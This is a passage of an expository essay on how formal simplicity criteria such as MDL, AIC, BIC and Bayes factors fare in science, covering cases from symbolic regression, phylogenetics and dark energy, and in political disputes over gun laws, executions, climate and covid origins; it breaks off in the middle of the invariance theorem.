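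Scientists often make choices like this one, between a few candidates they understand well. But the criteria take the data as given. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1936 that Mendel's results as a whole fit the theory suspiciously well, and BIC cannot detect such a problem.

### Recovering laws from data

Finding a law is harder when nobody has supplied the candidates. Symbolic regression programs search through formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as addition or square roots. A long enough formula can fit any data, so the programs need a way to trade accuracy against length. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) explains that description length measures both in the same units, so they can be compared.

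These programs do very well on textbook physics. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, while the leading commercial program recovered 71. A successor to AI Feynman measures error and complexity in bits and tolerates far more noise. In such tests, however, the experimenters know that a short formula exists and that the data include the right variables.

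Noise limits what any program can recover. Suppose a law has a term that takes 20 bits to write down and shortens the description of the data by 0.1 bits per observation. Including the term shortens the total description only after 200 observations. Doubling the noise cuts the reduction per observation to about a quarter, which raises the threshold to about 800 observations. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023) that no method can identify the true formula from a given set of observations if the noise exceeds a certain level.

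Ordinary search programs may also miss good formulas. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, avoids this by trying every formula up to a certain complexity and ranking them by MDL. He applied the method to three open problems: how the universe has expanded, how gravity behaves in galaxies, and what drove the universe's earliest expansion. For each problem, many formulas ranked above the standard ones. In an earlier study of the first problem, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira searched 5.2 million formulas and found about 40 that described the data more economically than the standard equation of cosmology, though at most one of them could be the law. The standard equation also follows from general relativity, which has passed many other tests, but the ranking did not count those tests in its favor.

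Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira also tested their method on artificial galaxy data, generated from a known law of gravity with the same errors and the same narrow range of accelerations as the real data. They concluded that the method could not be expected to recover the law. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) advises caution about finding new fundamental laws with symbolic regression. It describes systems of many interacting parts as more promising, since a formula might summarise their joint behaviour. A labour market is such a system, but employment data are probably closer in quality to the galaxy measurements than to textbook equations.

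MDL can also miss the correct model when the data contain no measurement error. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used six artificial languages, including strings of matched brackets and a tiny fragment of English. For each language, they started with a small neural network that predicted the next symbol perfectly. An evolutionary search then altered the network and kept changes that improved a score. Scores that penalised large weights, or only prediction errors, led to bigger networks that had memorised chance patterns in the training strings. On the English fragment, the loss of these networks on test strings was 13% to 39% above the best possible, while the loss of the network chosen by MDL was only 2% above it.

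For three of the languages, MDL kept a network of the same size. For the English fragment, it replaced the perfect network, which took 870 bits to describe, with one that took 414. The smaller network was slightly wrong, because it gave zero probability to something that can occur in the language, but its total description length was 457 bits shorter. Abudy and colleagues had built the perfect network by hand, so a shorter perfect one may exist.

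### Evolutionary trees

Biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees from the traits or DNA of species, and one traditional rule is to choose the tree that requires the fewest changes. Joseph Felsenstein proved in 1978 that this rule can lead to the wrong tree, and that adding data can make the error more likely.

In an invented example of his case, species A and B are close relatives, and so are C and D. Every trait has two forms. The lineages leading to A and C evolved quickly, so each has a 40% chance of ending with a different form from the one it started with. The chance is 10% for the lineages leading to B and D, and for the branch that connects the two pairs. A trait helps to choose between trees only if two species have one form and two have the other.

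| Which species share a form | Tree that needs fewest changes | Share of all traits |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | The true one | 6.8% |
| A with C, B with D | A wrong one | 12.4% |
| A with D, B with C | Another wrong one | 5.2% |

Of 1,000 traits, about 68 favour the true tree and 124 favour the tree that pairs A with C. With a million traits, the rule would almost certainly pick the wrong tree. The two fast lineages often evolve the same form independently, and the rule attributes the match to shared ancestry because one change is simpler than two. If p is the chance of change on the fast branches and q the chance on the slow ones, the rule fails whenever p² is greater than q(1 − q), as it is here (0.16 against 0.09).

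Counting changes is different from counting parameters. Under a model that allows different rates on different branches, the resemblance between A and C can be a coincidence, and given enough data the model will recover the true tree. Biologists now mostly use models of this kind, and they often use AIC or BIC to choose how detailed the model of DNA change should be. Abadi and colleagues (2019), in *Model selection may not be a mandatory step for phylogeny reconstruction*, found that the criteria often favored different models but led to very similar trees. Always using the most detailed standard model gave similar trees too. Biologists got better trees by considering better models, and the criterion they used to choose among them mattered little.

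### Dark energy

Cosmologists disagree about a question that looks ideal for a simplicity criterion. Dark energy is their name for whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. In the standard model its density never changes. The main rival describes the ratio of its pressure to its density as

w(a) = w0 + wa(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy corresponds to w0 = −1 and wa = 0, so the rival has two extra parameters.

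The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. In 2025 its team combined three years of data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from the early universe. A model in which dark energy changes over time fitted the combined data better than one in which it stays constant, by 3.1 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce an improvement that large about once in 500 tries. Adding one catalogue of supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distance, raised the figure to 4.2 standard deviations.

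Under AIC, the two extra parameters must improve the fit by more than 4. Under BIC, with thousands of data points, they must improve it by about 14 to 18, according to *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026). The improvements often fall between these thresholds. Mangang, Singh and Devi (2026) calculated both criteria in *Examining the Linear and Quadratic Dark Energy Parameterizations with DESI DR2*. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) computed the full Bayes factor for nearly the same data in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*. The table gives the scores from the first paper and the Bayes factors from the second, converted into odds.

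| Data | Gain in fit | AIC favours | BIC favours | Full Bayesian odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and CMB | 10.5 | Changing, by 6.5 | Constant, by 7.9 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| With Pantheon+ supernovae | 8.6 | Changing, by 4.6 | Constant, by 10.1 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| With DES supernovae, older calibration | 20.5 | Changing, by 16.5 | Changing, by 1.7 | 28 to 1 for changing |
| With DES supernovae, recalibrated | | | | 1.3 to 1 for constant |

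For DESI and the CMB alone, AIC favors changing dark energy, while BIC favors constant dark energy. BIC also approximates the Bayes factor poorly here. The BIC difference of 7.9 corresponds to odds of about 52 to 1 for constant dark energy, but the full calculation gives 1.8 to 1. One likely reason is that BIC treats the roughly 10,000 data points as equally informative. Nearly all of them come from the CMB, which reveals much more about the early universe than about recent changes in dark energy. BIC would favor changing dark energy if the effective number of observations were below about 190.

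The result of the full calculation depends on the prior. Ong and colleagues let w0 range from −3 to 1. Another team used −2 to 0, which is half as wide and excludes very little that fits the data. Using that narrower range would roughly double the support for changing dark energy and bring the odds for DESI and the CMB to about even. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, recommend stating a Bayes factor as betting odds and letting readers decide whether to take the bet. Few physicists would announce a discovery either way at 1.8 to 1 or at even odds.

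The supernova measurements mattered more than the choice of prior. Under the older calibration, the DES supernovae conflicted with DESI by 2.95 standard deviations if dark energy was constant. A model in which dark energy changes could accommodate this conflict, so even the Bayes factor favoured it. After the Dark Energy Survey's astronomers recalibrated the supernovae, the conflict shrank to 1.96 standard deviations and the odds moved towards constant dark energy by a factor of about 37. No penalty for complexity could have revealed that the calibration was off. Ong and colleagues found the problem by checking whether the datasets agreed.

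Nobody yet knows which verdict was right. In September 2026, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported on a larger supernova catalogue that again suggests dark energy is changing over time. DESI finished its planned five-year survey in April 2026, having observed more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. Berkeley Lab (2026), which manages the project, expects the first dark-energy results from the full data in 2027.

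### Forecasts of social and economic data

Forecasters soon learn whether they were right. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple methods with complex ones. None found that complexity improved accuracy on balance. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average.

Green and Armstrong's findings support formal simplicity criteria less than it seems, because they call a method simple if the people who rely on its forecasts can easily understand it. By this definition, an average of five easy forecasts is simple, although it takes longer to describe than any one of them, and a short program that nobody can follow is complex.

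Later competitions also complicate their conclusion. The M competitions, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, test methods on data the entrants have not seen. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 separate series, the six entries that relied purely on machine learning all lost to a plain average of three standard statistical methods. The winner combined a classical method with a neural network. In M5, two years later, entrants forecast 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The winner averaged several large machine-learning models and beat the best standard method by more than 20%.

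The Walmart series in M5 had much in common, so a model could learn how a holiday or a price cut affects sales from thousands of products at once. This gave it enough data to support many parameters. Most of the M4 series were largely unrelated. Someone who had applied the lesson of the earlier contests to M5 would have chosen a worse method.

Even with large amounts of data about each case, complex models do not always predict much better than simple ones. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on some 4,200 families, collected from birth to age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material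 hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and job loss. A regression with four predictors chosen by an expert did almost as well.

A simplicity criterion would presumably pick the four-variable model, which would be sensible for prediction. But the model leaves at least 80% of the variation unexplained, and its success does not show that only four things matter in a child's life. Hundreds of small influences could also matter, and 4,200 families may be too few to estimate them.

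Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) examined that possibility in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*. A sparse model uses only a few of the available predictors. The economists analysed six well-known datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, using a prior that allowed either a few sizeable effects or many small ones. The posterior usually spread over a wide range of models, often with many predictors. A researcher who insisted on one sparse model would still get one, but the data would support others with different variables nearly as well.

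This makes it risky to settle a contested factual claim by treating a variable's absence from the selected model as evidence that it has no effect. The minimum wage might be left out because another variable, such as the cost of living, carried much of the same information.

### Very large models

Some of the most successful recent scientific models, including those that predict the shapes of proteins, are enormous. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) ask whether scientists should still prefer simple models. One of the paper's 15 authors is Grünwald, who has done much to develop MDL.

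A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is inflexible, meaning that it fits few possible patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. Bayes factors and minimum description length (MDL) mainly penalise flexibility. In political arguments, people who call an explanation simple often mean that it names one cause, so these criteria give their arguments little support.

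Leaving components out of a model can change its answer to a causal question. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO boxes, in which the relationship between a box's price and the minimum age printed on it can come out positive, negative or zero, depending on which other variables the model includes, such as the number and weight of the pieces. They also describe a simulation in which artificial scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with better models of their world than those who chose experiments based on oversimplified models.

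Very large models also show that more parameters don't always mean more overfitting. As a model gains parameters, its errors on new data typically fall, then rise as it starts to fit noise. The errors can fall again once the model has many more parameters than data points, a pattern called double descent. In one example, the data come from a cubic curve, which has four parameters. A fitted curve with 21 parameters swings wildly, but one with 1,001 predicts about as well as the cubic. AIC and BIC would still penalize the larger model for all 1,001 parameters.

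Infinitely many settings of those parameters fit every data point exactly, and the fitting procedure tends to produce one that gives a smooth function. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularization, meaning that the preference for simplicity comes from the fitting and not from a penalty the modeller chose. They say it is still unclear how well such models perform in entirely new situations.

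Others go further and argue that large networks succeed because they prefer simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of them patternless, yet networks with random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found that this bias is strong enough to offset the much greater number of complex functions, and that it helps when the data have a simple structure. When they weakened the bias by setting the initial weights differently, the networks generalised worse.

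If they are right, large networks are evidence against measuring simplicity by counting parameters, as BIC does, but not against simplicity itself. A billion-parameter network can still have a short description length under a prequential code. A developer comparing large models would therefore have to give up BIC, the criterion easiest for outsiders to check.

### Testing a criterion before trusting it

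Simplicity criteria have done best where scientists, like Mendel, had clean measurements, a good hypothesis among the candidates, many observations, and a process that stayed the same. Felsenstein's biologists could have had a million perfectly measured traits and still been wrong, because their rule did not allow for unequal rates of change. The cosmologists study a very stable process, but the calibration of one telescope's supernovae was enough to change which model a criterion favored.

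Data on contested policies are often weak in several of these ways. Employment surveys contain sampling error, there are only 50 American states, and nobody has a complete list of what affects hiring. The process also changes over time, so a minimum-wage increase may have different effects in a recession and in a boom, or before and after employers can replace cashiers with machines.

Researchers can measure some of these weaknesses in advance, as Desmond and colleagues did for galaxies, by generating data from a known answer and checking whether the criterion recovers it. Suppose that in the invented 50-state panel a higher minimum wage lowers teenage employment by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.5 as before. Over many simulated panels, AIC would include the effect about 72% of the time. BIC would include it 51% of the time if researchers counted 50 observations, and 31%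 of the time if they counted 500. If the fall were two points, BIC with 500 observations would include it 93% of the time.

This check assumes that the models are otherwise correct, so the real chance of an error is probably higher. Even so, a developer could learn from it, before anyone looked at the real data, that BIC with 500 observations would miss a one-point fall about two times in three. If there were a fall of that size, an AI trained to report "no effect" whenever BIC left the effect out would be wrong equally often.

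## What happened when formal model comparison was applied to political disputes?

Over several decades, most American states have made it easier to carry a concealed gun by adopting right-to-carry or "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a permit to anyone outside a few excluded groups. Supporters argue that criminals will avoid victims who may be armed, while opponents expect more criminals to arm themselves and more arguments to end in shootings. Economists have tried to find out which effect is larger, using data much like the invented 50-state panel but covering counties as well as states and measuring crime instead of employment.

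### Gun laws before the National Research Council

John Lott and David Mustard began this research in 1997 with county crime figures from 1977 to 1992, a period in which ten states adopted right-to-carry laws. Lott's main model gives each county its own usual level of crime, allows for national changes from year to year, adjusts for dozens of characteristics such as income and age, and estimates one permanent shift after a law takes effect. He estimated that the laws cut murder by about 8% and violent crime overall by about 5%. Other researchers changed a few assumptions and estimated that the laws reduced crime by less or increased it.

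In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the dispute. The committee's chapter, *Right-to-Carry Laws*, includes several reruns of Lott's model.

| Data and controls | Violent crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992, Lott's reconstructed data and controls | −4.9% | −7.3% |
| 1977–1992, later corrected data, same controls | −1.8% | −9.0% |
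| 1977–2000, same controls | +4.1% | −8.3% |
| 1977–1992, corrected data, no controls | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| 1977–2000, no controls | +12.9% | −2.0% |

Sixteen more states adopted right-to-carry laws between 1993 and 1999, so adding those years should have improved the estimate. Instead, the estimated effect of the laws changed from a fall in violent crime to a rise. Crime had been rising before 1992, especially in big cities, and fell afterwards. Most of those cities were in states without these laws. Because the model assumes one national pattern for all counties, it could have wrongly attributed to the laws first the smaller rise in crime in states that had them, and then the smaller fall. The committee decided that the research supported no strong conclusion and that more work of the same kind was unlikely to produce one.

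James Q. Wilson, a criminologist on the committee, dissented on murder. He argued that nearly every estimate for murder was negative, and he saw no reason to take models without controls seriously. In the National Research Council's *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* (2005), the other members answered that several published estimates for murder were positive. They had also tried a second model of Lott's, in which a law changes the trend in crime, and murder appeared to rise when they used only the first five years after adoption. They doubted that any scientific criterion could identify the correct study.

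The review did not end the political dispute either. NRA-ILA (2005), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, repeated Lott's complaint that every member except Wilson had been anti-gun from the start. It would at least have been harder to make a similar charge of bias against a published formula.

BIC compares models of the same data, so it could not have decided between rows of the table that cover different years. One of Lott's controls is the arrest rate, which is undefined in a county that reported no crimes of the relevant type, so his model drops those counties. To compare it with a model without controls, someone would first have to choose one set of counties for fitting both.

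BIC could have been used to decide whether the law's effect belonged in Lott's model, but the result depends on a disputed standard error. His estimate for violent crime was about five standard errors from zero, which improves the fit by about 25 on BIC's scale. With roughly 3,000 counties and 16 years, the penalty is about 11, so the effect belongs in the model under BIC. But counties in the same state share a law and much else, and researchers who allowed for this raised the standard error from 1.0 to 2.3 or even 4.9 percentage points. At 2.3, the gain is only 4.5, which is less than the penalty if the observations are about 800 state-years and slightly more than the penalty if they are 50 states. At 4.9, the gain is 1.0, which is too small even under AIC, where the penalty is 2.

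The committee thought the smallest standard error was right for Lott's model, which already gives every county its own level of crime. It accepted that a larger one could be right if the law's effect varied randomly between states. The result of a BIC comparison therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes such variation.

### Averaging 624 models

Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015), in *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime*, thought Wilson had the stronger side of the argument. Conflicting models need not make a literature uninformative, they argued, because researchers can weigh the models against each other. They took county data for 1979 to 2000 from Lott's website and varied seven choices:

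- whether a law shifts the level of crime, changes its trend, or does both
- how finely to divide the population by age, race and sex
- whether to adjust for gun ownership or urbanisation
- whether to allow for national changes each year or for regional trends
- whether the law's effect can differ between places
- whether to treat laws and arrest rates as possible responses to crime
- whether to give populous counties more weight

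The choices combine into 624 models for violent crime and another 624 for property crime. Durlauf and colleagues computed the marginal likelihood of each model instead of approximating it with BIC.

The comparison settled the argument over whether to weight counties by population. Weighting was standard practice, but every weighted model scored worse than every unweighted one. The weighted models also tended to show larger increases in crime, so dropping them lowered the typical estimate. Models with national year effects nearly always scored better than those with regional trends, but both gave about the same estimate of the laws' effect.

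Among the remaining 312 models, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from a 15% fall to a 26% rise, with about half the estimates on each side of zero. Durlauf and colleagues gave all the models equal prior probability. Two very similar models then received 90.1% and 9.9% of the posterior weight, leaving almost nothing for the rest. The weighted average was a 4.3% rise in violent crime over the first three years, with a standard error of 1.35 points. Taken at face value, that makes it more than 99% likely that the laws increase violent crime.

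The result depended on the priors on the models' coefficients. When Durlauf and colleagues assumed that the coefficients were probably closer to zero, the penalty for complexity shrank and the comparison favored more complicated models. Those models estimated very small effects on violent crime, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An AI trained on the first calculation would have been almost sure of an increase, while one trained on the second would have had no reason to expect any. Even in the first calculation, the estimate for states that had not yet adopted a law was a rise of 8.4% with a standard error of 9.0, which would be little use to a legislator in one of those states.

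Much of the disagreement about violent crime comes from whether a model allows for states passing laws in response to crime. Almost all the models that take laws as given show a fall in violent crime, while most of those that allow for this response show a rise. To separate the law's effect from the response, the second group uses an instrument, a variable that influences whether a state adopts the law but affects crime in no other way. The instrument here was the Republican share of the presidential vote.

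Models with instruments nearly always had the higher marginal likelihood. But a high score cannot establish that Republican voting affects crime only through gun laws, since Republican areas may also differ in policing or sentencing. Durlauf and colleagues chose not to penalise these models for the extra parameters that predict laws and arrests, because they wanted to score only the explanations of crime. That choice is defensible, but it favours the models with instruments, which mostly show a rise in crime.

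For property crime, one model received essentially all the weight. It showed an immediate fall of 12% that would fade and eventually reverse. Durlauf and colleagues warned against taking this result literally. Suppose crime is already falling, and a harmful law slows the fall, then slows it further a few years later. A straight line fitted to the years after the law will start too low, so the model will show a sudden improvement that never happened. Durlauf and colleagues concluded that the evidence for an average effect in either direction was weak.

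### Later evidence on guns

Researchers have since moved towards the view that shall-issue laws do harm. By 2023 the research organisation RAND, in its long-running review of the literature, rated the evidence that these laws increase firearm violence as "supportive" (RAND, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). The final scheduled edition of that review drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026).

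Some newer work tests for confounding, where something else influences both the passage of a law and crime. Carlisle Moody and Lott reported in 2022 that looser laws on carrying guns reduce homicide. Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2024), in *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide*, reanalysed that work with an event study, which follows states year by year before and after a change in the law. Comparing states that changed their laws with states that didn't is fair only if, after adjusting for the controls, homicide in both groups would have followed parallel paths without the change. Bondy and colleagues found that Moody and Lott's model violated this assumption.

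Many states now let people carry a concealed gun without a permit. *Jumping the Gun* (2026) applies event studies to these permitless-carry laws and estimates a 7% increase in violent crime. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* notes that most earlier studies pooled permitless with shall-issue laws, which limits what we can learn from them about permitless carry. A criterion applied only to those pooled models would not have exposed this problem.

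### Executions and murder

In 1978 a National Research Council panel found no useful evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. Research revived after states resumed executions, and again produced opposite answers. Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd's 2003 study of county data from 1977 to 1996 is usually cited for the claim that each execution prevents 18 murders. In 2005 Donohue and Wolfers changed a few details of its model, and in some versions executions were associated with *more* murders.

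*Model Uncertainty and the Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* (Cohen-Cole, Durlauf and colleagues, 2007) built models from the differences between the two studies. Dezhbakhsh and colleagues had used six measures of Republican voting, one per presidential election, to help predict how states use the death penalty. Donohue and Wolfers tried combining these into one measure, and also tried leaving out Texas or California. Cohen-Cole and colleagues kept both states in the data but let the effects of arrests, death sentences and executions differ there. Together with six ways of measuring the risk of execution, these choices gave 12,288 models, which they weighted using BIC.

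On average, the models implied that an execution prevents 49 murders, with a standard error of 39. (The paper's conclusion gives 36 and 26 instead.) Models in which executions save lives held 72% of the weight, including 53% on models in which each execution prevents at least 20 murders. About 15% of the weight was on models in which each execution leads to more than 20 extra murders.

Weighting the models by BIC made little difference to the answer on whether executions save or cost lives. The share showing lives saved is 72% whether the models are weighted by BIC or counted equally. The weighting did remove most of the influence of some models with very large estimates, the largest of which was 364 lives per execution.

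Averaging the models mattered more. The model with the most weight gave an estimate of 52 lives saved, with a standard error of 3.4. Reporting that model alone would have made the answer seem very precise. The average was almost the same, but its standard error was more than ten times as large because it included the disagreement between models.

Cohen-Cole and colleagues made some important choices without using BIC. Their average gives equal weight to the six measures of execution risk, although these produce estimates from 11 lives lost to 137 saved. All their models also assume that police budgets, court spending, prison admissions and Republican voting affect murder only through arrests, death sentences and executions. Donohue and Wolfers had disputed the use of these variables as instruments, but Cohen-Cole and colleagues set that dispute aside to see how much the other differences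 mattered. Executions are also rare outside a handful of states, so the results depend heavily on whether Texas is comparable with the rest of the country.

Cohen-Cole and colleagues judged the evidence that executions deter murder to be weak, and they found no good evidence that executions increase it. A developer would have weak grounds for rewarding an AI that says deterrence is 72% likely, because that figure adds up the weights of models whose best estimate is above zero, however uncertain each estimate is, and assumes that one of the 12,288 models is true. Durlauf, Fu and Navarro returned to the question in *Assumptions Matter* (2012) to learn how substantive assumptions about murder change the estimates. Summing up this work, Durlauf and colleagues report that claims of deterrence depended on particular sets of assumptions, which the data did not strongly favor over the alternatives.

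### Better fit and less confounding

A regression can fit better without being less confounded, as Horowitz (2005) explains in *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, an appendix to the 2004 report. As with the minimum wage, nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers estimate it from places that are similar on chosen control variables. The controls are right if, among places that match on them, those with and without the law would on average have had the same crime rate under the same law. No test can confirm this, because it concerns crime rates that nobody observed.

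BIC can favour a confounded model. In an invented example, 25 of 50 states adopt a gun law that has no effect. A drug epidemic, which nobody has recorded, raises violent crime by 10 points on some index in 5 of the states with the law and 15 of those without. Average crime is therefore 4 points lower in the states with the law. Other differences between states have a standard deviation of 3 points. Adding a 4-point effect of the law to the model then improves the fit term in BIC by about 6.5, while the penalty for the extra parameter is 3.9, so BIC favours the false model by between three and four to one. With 500 counties in the same proportions, the odds rise to nearly 5 trillion to one.

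BIC correctly indicates that the law helps to predict crime in these data, but it would be a mistake to interpret that as a causal effect. More data could correct the minimum-wage model that left out local booms, because the booms had been recorded, whereas here more data makes the error look more certain.

Researchers sometimes catch such errors with a different kind of test. Donohue found in 2002 that the *future* adoption of a right-to-carry law helped predict crime before the law existed, even after he adjusted for many characteristics. A law can hardly affect crime years before it passes, so the adopting states must have differed in some way the controls missed. Failing such a test is a good reason to doubt a model, however well it scores in a formal comparison, though a model that passes may still be confounded.

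Adding controls can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a gun law increases shootings, and a researcher adjusts for the number of people treated in hospital for gunshot wounds. Hospital figures follow shootings closely, so the fit improves enormously and BIC favors the extra variable. But the model now compares places with equal numbers of wounded people, which hides most of the increase the law caused. Lott defended his work partly by pointing to its unusually long list of controls. Horowitz replies that such a list can also be too long.

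He also gives a real example in which a small change to a formula changes a political conclusion. He fitted two models of homelessness to figures on American cities published in 1987. The models were identical except that one included each city's housing vacancy rate and the other included 1 divided by that rate. In the first model, cities with rent control had 3.2 more homeless people per 1,000 residents, a statistically significant difference. In the second, rent control had no significant effect, and homelessness was higher where few homes were vacant.

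The two models have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC would choose the one that fits better. Judging by the standard errors, that is the second, by roughly four to one. This doesn't show that rent control is harmless, because the scores are the same whether or not it is correct to adjust for vacancies. If rent control causes homelessness, it may do so by creating a shortage of homes, and a model that adjusts for vacancies removes that part of its effect. If vacancies are low for unrelated reasons, the adjustment is correct.

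None of the gun-law models the 2004 committee examined passed a standard test of whether the form of the equation fits the data. They were therefore misspecified, and ranking them would have meant ranking false models. Horowitz doubted that a search for a better form would succeed, because the number of possible equations grows quickly with the number of variables.

Some economists respond by reporting results under a range of assumptions instead of choosing one model. *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* recommends this approach, with assumptions ranging from weak, believable ones to strong ones that give more precise answers. For instance, one can assume that crime in two states would have differed by no more than a stated amount without the law. The result is often a range of possible effects instead of one figure. An AI could report such results honestly by saying which assumptions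 each conclusion requires, but a developer would still have to judge which assumptions are worth mentioning.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

Nate Breznau and colleagues tested how much analysts' choices matter by giving 73 teams the same data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams chose their own models, and some estimates were positive while others were negative. George Borjas and Breznau later compared the results with the researchers' views on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more favourable effects of immigration. This could happen without anyone cheating, because a researcher can sincerely find one design more sensible than another and stop looking when the answer seems reasonable.

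A simplicity criterion could directly rank the teams' models, independently of the researchers' views, only where the models predict the same thing. Suppose one team predicts answers on a four-point scale and another first reduces them to yes or no. If the answers are evenly spread, recording 1,000 of them takes 2,000 bits in the first form and 1,000 bits in the second. The second description is shorter because the team discarded half the information, and its model may be no better. The same problem arises when teams study different countries or years.

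An organiser could require every team to encode the whole file, as Bowery's contest would, but the ranking would then depend mostly on how well each team described the rest of the survey. When teams disagree about whether to adjust for a variable such as unemployment, the criterion would favour the model that predicts better. That model could give the wrong total effect of immigration on support for social policies if immigration affects support partly through unemployment.

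A criterion would still have been useful for narrower choices. It could have shown, for example, whether the data favoured a curved relationship over a straight one, or effects that differ between countries over a single common effect. Committing to it in advance would also have stopped teams from choosing whichever of these versions gave the result they wanted. Researchers would still have had to decide what to measure and what to hold constant.

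### Has global warming accelerated?

Climate scientists agree that the world is warming but have disagreed about whether the warming has recently sped up. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested records of global temperature for changes in the rate of warming, using models that let the trend change at dates estimated from the data. In most of the records, they could not detect a change after the 1970s. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, and then found that warming had accelerated.

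These conclusions can both be right, because removing natural variation makes a bend easier to see. Suppose a bend in the trend improves the fit to a 50-year record by 3. The bend takes two parameters, one for its date and one for the new slope, so BIC's penalty is 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8, and BIC rejects the bend. If an adjustment halves the size of the random fluctuations without changing the bend, the gain quadruples to 12 and BIC accepts it.

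The criterion can decide whether adding a bend to the trend in a given temperature series improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The result depends on the series, the starting year, and the assumption about how much one warm year makes the next one warmer. It also depends on the adjustment for El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, which is an estimate with its own errors. The fairest comparison would include these three influences in the models with and without a bend, and penalise both for the parameters needed. Even then, failing to detect an acceleration would be a poor reason for an AI to say that warming has not accelerated, since a real change may be too recent to stand out.

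### Explicit odds on the origin of covid-19

People have also applied formal methods other than regression to political disputes. Rootclaim, a company that analyses disputed events with Bayes's rule, argued in a public debate that covid-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its opponent, Peter Miller, argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at a market in the city. The two judges decided for Miller. Participants and observers assigned explicit odds to the main pieces of evidence, yet their final odds differed enormously.

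Part of such a gap comes from multiplying Bayes factors. If two people consider ten pieces of evidence, and their Bayes factors for each piece differ by a factor of three in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of about 59,000, even though each single disagreement may look reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, and when people disagree about that, one may count twice some evidence that the other counts once.

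Much of the argument was about the many early cases linked to the market. Suppose one analyst thinks a laboratory leak would produce such a cluster only once in 10,000 times. Another agrees with the reasoning but allows a 5% chance that the cluster arose mainly because doctors looked for cases near the market. The second analyst must then put the probability of seeing that cluster after a leak at 1 in 20 or more, which is at least 500 times higher. No regression had estimated either figure, and such outbreaks are too rare to check the figures against a long record.

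A simplicity criterion would barely have narrowed the gap. "It came from a laboratory" and "it came from a market" are about equally short, and even a ten-bit difference in length would change the odds by a factor of only about 1,000. The disagreement was mostly about how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, and whoever writes the models must supply those probabilities before the criterion can be applied.

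## How far does the verdict depend on the language the models are written in?

A ten-bit difference between two hypotheses can also vanish when somebody rewrites them in another programming language. Changing the language alters a string's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) by at most a constant, but that constant can be far larger than the differences that matter in most political disputes.

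### The invariance theorem

Take two universal computers, U and V, each able to imitate any other. To make U imitate V, a programmer begins the input with a translator, which tells U how to read V's programs. Write K_U(V) for the length of the shortest such translator. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves that for every string s

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

The proof is short.

1. Let p be the shortest program that prints s on V. Its length is K_V(s).
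2. Let x be the shortest translator that makes U imitate V. Its length is K_U(V).
3. Give U the input x followed by p. U imitates V, runs p and prints s. So U has a program for s of length K_U(V) + K_V(s), and its shortest program cannot be longer than that.

Swapping U and V gives a limit in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, however long s is. *Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of taking this as a reason to pick any universal machine and define everything relative to it. This is reasonable for very long strings.

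A comparison between hypotheses involves two description lengths, and a change of language can lengthen one while it shortens the other. Suppose hypothesis A is shorter than hypothesis B by G bits on U. Moving to V can lengthen A by at most K_V(U) and shorten B by at most K_U(V), so

lead of A on V ≥ G − K_U(V) − K_V(U)

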